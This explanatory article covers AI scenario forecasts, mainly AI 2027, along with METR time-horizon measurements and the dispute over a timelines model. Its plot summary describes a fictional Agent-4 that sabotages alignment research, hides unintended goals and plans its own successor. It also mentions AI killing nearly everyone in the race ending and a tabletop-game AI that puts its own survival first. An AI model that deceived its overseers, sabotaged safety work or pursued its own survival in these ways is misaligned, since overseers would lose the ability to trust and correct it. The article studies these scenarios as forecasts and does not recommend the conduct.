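# Scenario forecasts of transformative AI and the choice between racing and slowing down

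## What scenario forecasts of AI are

A scenario forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a concrete story of one possible future, which its writers offer as a prediction that others can later check. It dates events to a month or year and gives figures for things like how much computing power a company owns, how fast its research moves and how far behind its rivals are. The most famous is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. The story begins in mid-2025, when AI systems are clumsy assistants. During 2027 they come to outperform people at every mental task, and the story follows the consequences into later years. In October 2027 the plot splits into two endings, one in which the leading American company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

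These forecasts deal with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo and his co-authors found most claims about it frustratingly vague, so they tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", knowing that this meant depicting one of many possible futures.

### Scenarios, odds and plans

The word "scenario" has an older use in planning, where it means almost the opposite of a prediction. According to the business magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell borrowed the idea around 1970. *Scenarios* (Pierre Wack, 1985) describes an early attempt in Shell's French branch. The planners combined the possible answers to two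 questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four futures, but nobody could base a decision on them.

The scenarios that Wack thought useful came later, after Shell's planners had learned to separate what was already settled from what was still uncertain. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, anyone can predict that the flood will reach the towns downstream, and roughly on which day. The planners reasoned in the same way about oil. The Gulf states had one valuable resource and strong reason to make it last, so they would limit production, and prices would rise unless there was something close to a world depression. According to the *Harvard Business Review*, this prepared Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date. Wack thought it was a mistake to search for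 a better single forecast, since too many forces work against getting the right one. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), an article on the company's later practice, states more bluntly that scenarios are not predictions.

Unlike Wack, scenario forecasters try to predict what will happen. They may offer alternative stories, but they present one as their best guess, or close to it, and accept that events can prove them wrong.

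A probability forecast also makes a checkable claim about the future, but it gives the odds of an event by a certain date instead of telling a story. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. This kind of forecast doesn't explain how the event would come about. A scenario does, but it doesn't show how likely the events are, a gap that *AI 2027* partly filled by publishing odds alongside its story.

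The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode when the scenario came out, the single most likely year for AI to reach general human ability. Their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a somewhat better chance than any other year but spreads most of the remaining probability thinly over the decades after it, the mode is 2027 and the median can still fall in the 2030s. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo's own median for the start of very rapid progress had already moved to 2028, and that others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures they had in mind. Many readers evidently took the title as a firm prediction, because in November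 2025 the authors added a note saying that they did not know exactly when such AI would arrive.

Finally, a recommendation is a claim about what people should do. *AI 2027* says it does not make one. It favors slowing down at the October 2027 fork but does not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. The same group, the AI Futures Project, later published *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which also has a year-by-year story and supporting research but calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". It assumes that the American government makes only good choices and forecasts how every other country would behave. It is therefore a conditional forecast, and if Washington never adopts the plan, events will not show whether the rest of the story was right.

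People sometimes use one of these forms for the purpose of another. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan. The planners prepare for it because it is plausible and would be grave, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Kokotajlo's team use the same comparison to defend their decision to write *AI 2027*.

### Compute and algorithms

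The systems in these scenarios are very large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules programmed line by line. A developer starts with an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network predicts text well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. The result is called a model.

One is more computing power, or compute. Researchers measure it in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that training takes. According to *AI 2027*, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. The fictional Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷, two hundred times as much as GPT-4. This growth requires money, chips and electricity.

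The other is better algorithms, meaning training methods that get the same ability from less compute, or more ability from the same amount. *AI 2027* credits algorithms with about half of current progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives a similar split, with each source adding about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly three. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models from different years can be compared. Aschenbrenner counted a further gain from "unhobbling", his term for changes that turn a chatbot into an agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself.

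The split matters because AI can speed up algorithmic progress much sooner than growth in compute. Research on algorithms consists of thinking, writing code and running experiments, all of which a model can help with, whereas new chips have to come out of factories. *AI 2027* measures this help with an AI R&D progress multiplier, the number of times faster algorithms improve with AI than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. At a multiplier of ten, with the supply of compute growing as before, half of progress runs at ten times its usual speed and half at the usual speed. The average is 5.5, and *AI 2027* puts the overall speedup at about five times.

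### AGI, takeoff and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the thinking work people do. Definitions vary. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while some forecasters require a system to match the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Part of that gap comes from the difference between what AI can do and what people have done with it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major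 effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period leading up to it, starting when AI automates coding or research. This period could be short if better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Forecasters call a very fast takeoff an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thought that hundreds of millions of AGIs might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. *AI 2027* depicts a nine-month takeoff, from March to December 2027, but treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible.

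Alignment is the question of whether an AI has the goals and principles its developers intended. A company can write those principles down and train a model on them, but it cannot look inside the model and confirm that the training worked. For example, training for honesty rewards answers that graders judge to be honest. Where graders cannot check, a model that has learned to sound truthful gets the same reward as one that tells the truth. Telling them apart would require better interpretability, the set of methods for examining a model's internals to find out what it is computing.

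### Four documents, 2021 to 2026

The scenarios that led to *AI 2027* began with *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post that Kokotajlo published on August 6, 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, continuing year by year through 2026. He made the prediction as realistic as he could, and complained that most stories about the future start from an ending and work backwards. In the post, companies fine-tune large models into chatbots, a wave of hype fades and returns, the United States and China fight over chips, and AI assistants finally do serious work in 2026. He expected reality to diverge from it quickly, but Alexander judged it close enough to pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, and a promised sequel on 2027 and beyond did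 not appear while he worked there.

Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI, on a team whose job was to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. That June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* and launched an investment fund for AGI, so he had a financial stake in the subject. The essay makes recommendations as well as predictions. It calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and its chapter titles include "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail". It argues from trend lines and contains little narrative. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) classed it as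 a manifesto, along with an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and distinguished *AI 2027* from both.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors on *AI 2027* included Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest; Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style and takes no credit for the forecast. He names L Rudolf L and Josh C as earlier writers of detailed scenarios like this one, and thinks *AI 2027* improves on their work through its greater detail and published research.

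*AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026. Its named authors are Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In its story, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explained that he wrote less of it than of *AI 2027* and stayed off the list of authors partly so that he could discuss it freely.

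### The plot of AI 2027 up to October 2027

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a leading AI company invented to avoid singling out a real one. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and training Agent-1, a model designed mainly to help with AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. China's best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, held back by American export controls that leave China with about 12% of the world's AI compute. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese government starts to pool researchers and new chips around DeepCent. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and does not release it. Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February, and American cyberattacks in reply do little damage. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3. Earlier models wrote out a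 chain of thought in words before answering, but Agent-3 reasons in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that pass around inside the model and that people cannot read. It can also do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but algorithmic progress rises only to four times its unaided speed because there is a limit to how much extra coding helps.

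By June the multiplier is ten. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public, and by August the White House regards the contest with China as an arms race. In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and neither the staff nor Agent-3, which monitors it, can follow its reasoning. *AI 2027* supposes that training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty and left Agent-4 with goals nobody intended. Agent-4 plans to design its successor to serve those goals. OpenBrain's safety team finds only indirect signs of this. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when the team adds random noise to it, as though it had been sabotaging the work, and probes of its internals keep registering thoughts of deception and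 takeover, though they also give false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and after the public outcry the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4, as the worried researchers ask, or to continue, as their opponents urge because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind.

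## How a scenario is written, and whether one story can be a forecast

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 post. They started with the months up to mid-2025, and when they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started over. Writing in order makes it harder to bend events toward a catastrophe chosen in advance, because the writer has to ask at each step what a company with those chips and those rivals would do next.

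Lifland described the work in a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team also produced research supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals that AI systems might have, but the story was only partly based on them. Dean did much of the compute forecast early, and the team used its numbers directly in the story. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped set the spacing between milestones, but Lifland told Filan that these two forecasts otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. An error in the timelines model therefore weakens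 the published case for 2027, but Kokotajlo chose the year by his own judgment.

The authors reached the race ending first, by following their best guesses about what would happen. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, that the second ending was harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult starting position. For a while they tried to write a version in which two or three months of slowing down was not enough to solve alignment and the world managed a longer delay, but Lifland said they could not make the geopolitics realistic. In the published ending a few months are enough, which requires some luck. The slowdown ending deserves less weight as a prediction than the race ending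 because the authors chose its outcome in advance.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The AI Futures Project also offers payment for criticism on its *About Us* page: $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on something that would have substantially altered the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative.

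### Tabletop exercises

The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games about a crisis. Each lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose that month because it was the last point in the scenario that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments would start to consider extreme moves.

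Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one session, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Other players took the roles of the President and a chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace set by *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

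Most sessions end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, and sometimes China invades Taiwan. A few have escalated to a third world war.

An author writing alone makes everyone's decisions, and can easily have the Chinese government do whatever the plot needs. The games help with this because a person playing China wants China to do well, and will look for moves that the author missed. Repeating the game with different people also gives a rough idea of which events depend on who is playing, as an invasion of Taiwan does and cyberattacks apparently do not.

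The games are not evidence about how fast AI will improve, because the facilitator sets the pace beforehand. They also can't show how likely misalignment is when dice decide whether the AI is misaligned. Even the human players' decisions are limited evidence, because past players include congressional staffers and researchers from leading AI companies, who know the subject but have never had to make these decisions as heads of government. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would have had better plans than his. The scenario's starting date has also moved. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a session in Montréal, starts the scenario in January 2028.

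### Writing several futures side by side

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents and come to dominate the market. In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident slows development. "Arms Race" describes government-backed competition between the United States and China, and "Takeoff" describes AI that automates its own research.

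The Centre for Future Generations published its method in detail. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, or whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. Shell's French planners began the same way, but with two questions and four futures. The Centre's staff then discarded combinations that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority unless AI research was automated. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten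 narratives, drafted these year by year, and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts.

The Centre considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. The staff left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said they did this because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, not because the omitted futures are unlikely. Readers therefore cannot estimate the chance of a bad outcome from the number of bad endings in the set.

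A team that writes several futures doesn't have to settle its disagreements. In an early draft of "Arms Race", the rivalry led to open conflict. Some reviewers expected a long standoff, so the Centre kept both as separate endings. Kokotajlo's team had to pick one course of events for each ending, and readers can judge the team by how well these match what happens. In "Plateau", progress flattens out by late 2026, but the Centre never claimed that this would happen, so a different outcome would hardly count against it.

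The Centre's set of scenarios is more useful than *AI 2027* to a minister who wants to know whether a policy would still work in different futures, but it is much less informative about which future to expect. It is also not an independent check on *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts and the Centre used the *AI 2027* compute projections as an upper bound for most of its own.

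### The odds against a detailed story

A story with many events will almost certainly not come true in full. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty steps, it is about 1%.

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a single event within it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher odds, even though every future with both events also includes the suspension. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the suspension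 easier to imagine, so people judge it more likely.

Lifland told Filan that one advantage of a scenario is that it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That may well be a good reason to write one, but the feeling is not evidence that the events will happen, and this should worry anyone who finds *AI 2027* convincing.

Still, 11% is the wrong figure for a scenario whose steps are connected. If AI automates coding in 2027, then faster research, attempts to steal the models and alarm in the White House all become more likely. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, allowed for such connections when they estimated how long AI would take to acquire the abilities a superhuman coder needs. In their simulation, the waiting times are positively correlated, so when one ability comes late, the others tend to come late too.

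The effect can be large. For example, AI might be equally likely to be easy to improve, giving each of the ten steps a 95% chance, or hard to improve, giving each a 65% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true would still give any single step 80%, but the chance of all ten is now about 31%, nearly three times the earlier answer. Almost all of that 31% comes from the case where AI is easy to improve.

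This only works if each 80% figure is estimated without regard to what happened earlier in the story. If each figure is instead the chance of a step given everything before it, the whole ten-step sequence has an 11% chance, however strongly the steps are connected. Someone who writes period by period, taking the past as given, will tend to estimate chances in this second way. For a ten-step story to have even a 60% chance, each step would need about a 95% chance given the ones before it.

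A better defence is that many of the details don't matter. *AI 2027* has the Defense Department hire OpenBrain through a particular kind of contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that they were not at all confident in that choice and made it "for the sake of concreteness", but nothing later in the story depends on it. In the race ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. Lifland thinks that once misaligned AI runs everything, it would find one method or another. The AI systems in the story also come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that result a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said any other specific guess would have been unlikely too.

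The authors wanted to get the large claims about timing, misalignment and government involvement right, and it is fair to judge the scenario mainly on those. But a forecaster can always decide afterwards that a failed prediction was only a detail. Excusing a wrong detail is most convincing where the authors marked it as arbitrary in advance, as they did with the contract.

Details also make mistakes easier to find. The notes to *AI 2027* predict that AI agents in mid-2025 will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Readers can compare these predictions with the actual scores. They would learn little from checking a forecast that said only that agents will improve, because such a vague prediction is hard to get wrong. Writing out the details can also expose problems before publication, as when the team found that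 it could not write a believable longer slowdown.

A scenario can also turn out too normal if its writer always picks the most likely next event. In Lifland's example, some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer would never include it, because in any given month it probably won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably erred in this direction and should have included more surprises, although critics could have pointed to each one as improbable.

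A single story can be a forecast, but mostly of the general course of events. Each of its main claims needs its own probability, and the full sequence is unlikely to happen.

### The year in the title

The argument over the name *AI 2027* is about which date should represent a range of possible dates. Forecasts of AI milestones are usually skewed, because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can come only a little sooner than expected but can come decades later. The table shows a skewed distribution with invented figures.

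| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 9% | 46% |
| 2030 | 7% | 53% |
| After 2030 | 47% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because no other single year has a higher probability. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs thinks 2027 is the most likely year and also that there is a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

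The authors' real forecasts had the same lopsided shape. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Lifland and Jurkovic reported that 2027 was among the most likely years in all of their models. According to the AI Futures Project, one reason for the long tail is that compute and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years. If the milestone doesn't come soon, progress towards it slows and the remaining uncertainty is spread over more years.

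When the team began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, the same year as in the story. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The team kept the story's date, partly because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year and partly, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, because "it would be annoying to change". Team members' medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

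Some critics thought this was misleading, and that a team with those medians should have set its story in 2029 or 2030. Others accepted the date but disliked having it in the title, because the authors would lose credibility if 2027 passed without AGI. Defenders replied that a story can use any plausible year if the authors are open about their odds. They also said that a short title with a date attracted attention. The team had considered other titles, including "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

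The defenders are right about the story but less persuasive about the title. Far more people see a title than read the notes, and at publication the authors put the statement that their medians were later than 2027 in the first footnote. They did not move it into the foreword until their note of November 2025.

The confusion got worse after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of December. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. On January 27, 2026, the team responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that some articles implied the team had once been confident about 2027. Some had also compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so starting from 2027 made the change look about a year bigger than it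 was. Some had also mistaken the default dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's assumptions.

The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first. They also wrote to each of the publications, according to a comment under the clarification. One replied and denied that anything was wrong with its article.

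## Forecasting when AI can take over coding

*AI 2027* estimated when AI would be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company, and then how quickly later stages of AI development would follow. The forecasters' later work takes the same approach, starting with coding because researchers have to write code to test their ideas for better algorithms. Choosing which experiments to run takes a separate skill, research taste, which the forecasters model as a later stage.

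Coding is also one of the areas where AI has improved fastest. A computer can check whether a program works, so developers can automatically reward a model when it does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this training is much harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

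The forecasters originally predicted when AI would become a superhuman coder, the level that Agent-3 reaches in the scenario. In their full definition, such an AI is as productive as a company whose programmers all match the best one, work 30 times faster and have 30 copies each. Since December 2025 they have mostly forecast a somewhat easier milestone, the Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

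### How METR measures time horizons

Most of the evidence for these forecasts has come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Staff check the runs for cheating, then fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The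 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

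Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but growth sped up during that period. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's January 2026 update, put the new pace at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep up that pace once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their compute.

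*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her prediction was much too conservative. In November, METR published new results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

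### What a horizon leaves out

These figures have become less precise as models have improved. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to estimate how long humans would take instead of measuring it. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The method of analysis also matters more when models fail few of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

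The same proportional increase in task length may not always require the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon was rising through the 2-to-30-minute range would seem to be improving faster than it was.

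The type of task is the more serious limitation for a forecast of automated coding. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which most jobs lack, and METR reports that AI does worse on messier tasks. It likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The November update included some tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

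*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these horizons with OpenAI and Google data on internal research tasks. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as either. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

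A gap of this kind needn't mean a long delay. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter but grew just as fast, they would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months at METR's recent pace. But Ramez Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will grow every month. Four months is a short period to judge from, but the slower growth is better evidence against an early date than the size of the gap.

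### From a horizon to a date

The simplest forecast uses the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon at which AI could take over coding. The number of doublings required is log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon). Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the time until AI reaches the required horizon.

Lifland and Jurkovic's model for *AI 2027* started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland, who gave more weight to the differences between METR's tasks and real work, chose ten years.

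They also disagreed with METR's simple extrapolation that the trend is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about 40% probability to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. The table applies both trends to the two thresholds, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

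| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement adds more than two years to the wait on the exponential trend, but only about eight months on the superexponential trend, because the later doublings are much quicker. The term 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds 45 months. The superexponential trend therefore completes infinitely many doublings, and reaches an infinite horizon, in the time the exponential trend takes to double ten times.

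In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)),

where H₀ is the starting horizon. The exponent is negative, so H(t) goes to infinity as t approaches T₀/α. After that date the formula no longer gives a meaningful answer.

### The dispute over the original model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model and its code. The critique's most striking point was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite, T₀/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

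The result therefore depended heavily on α, but the forecasters fixed α at 10% in every simulation and gave no reason for that value. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months with an α of 5%, 45 months with 10%, and 30 months with 15%.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave some reasons for expecting the trend to accelerate. The first was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also considered the argument that AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, but conceded that it might not, because METR counts how often a model succeeds without comparing it to people, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. Titotal doubted that the first reason applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

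METR's data could not settle how time horizons will grow. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well, though one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. METR had compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But that doesn't rule out a later acceleration.

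The model also assumed that AI speeds up AI research, and it applied this separate acceleration even to the trend labelled exponential. Titotal tested this part of the model by running it backwards, which implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

Two other complaints were about presentation. *AI 2027* included a graph of a curve rising through METR's data, and both Alexander and Kokotajlo later compared new models with it. The curve did not come from the forecasting model, and its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. The write-up also fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human score. But the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the RE-Bench curve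 had informed those choices.

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted several of its points. After comparing the graph with actual runs of the simulation, he agreed that it did not represent the model. But he defended publishing even a badly flawed model if it was the least bad one available, since readers could then see the reasoning and improve on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another response, welcomed the scrutiny but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. In July 2025 the forecasters corrected the model, which moved its median about 1.5 years later.

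Titotal was right on the most important point, that much of the model's result came from an assumption about acceleration that the data could not test. The model was therefore less independent as evidence for an early date than it looked. This doesn't show that automated coding is far away. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months is already shorter than the model's starting value of 4.5 months, though longer than the roughly 2.5 months that the superexponential curve implied for November 2026. However, a trend line fitted to many AI models would be slow to show such a change.

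### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a replacement, the *AI Futures Model*. It still uses METR's trend, but now to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. It then projects when the leading company will have that much. The date moves later if the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly, and earlier if AI speeds up research. The model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and visitors to its website can substitute their own.

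With Lifland's median assumptions and a superexponential trend, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gave December 2031. The authors divided the five-year difference into four parts:

| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year later |
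| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
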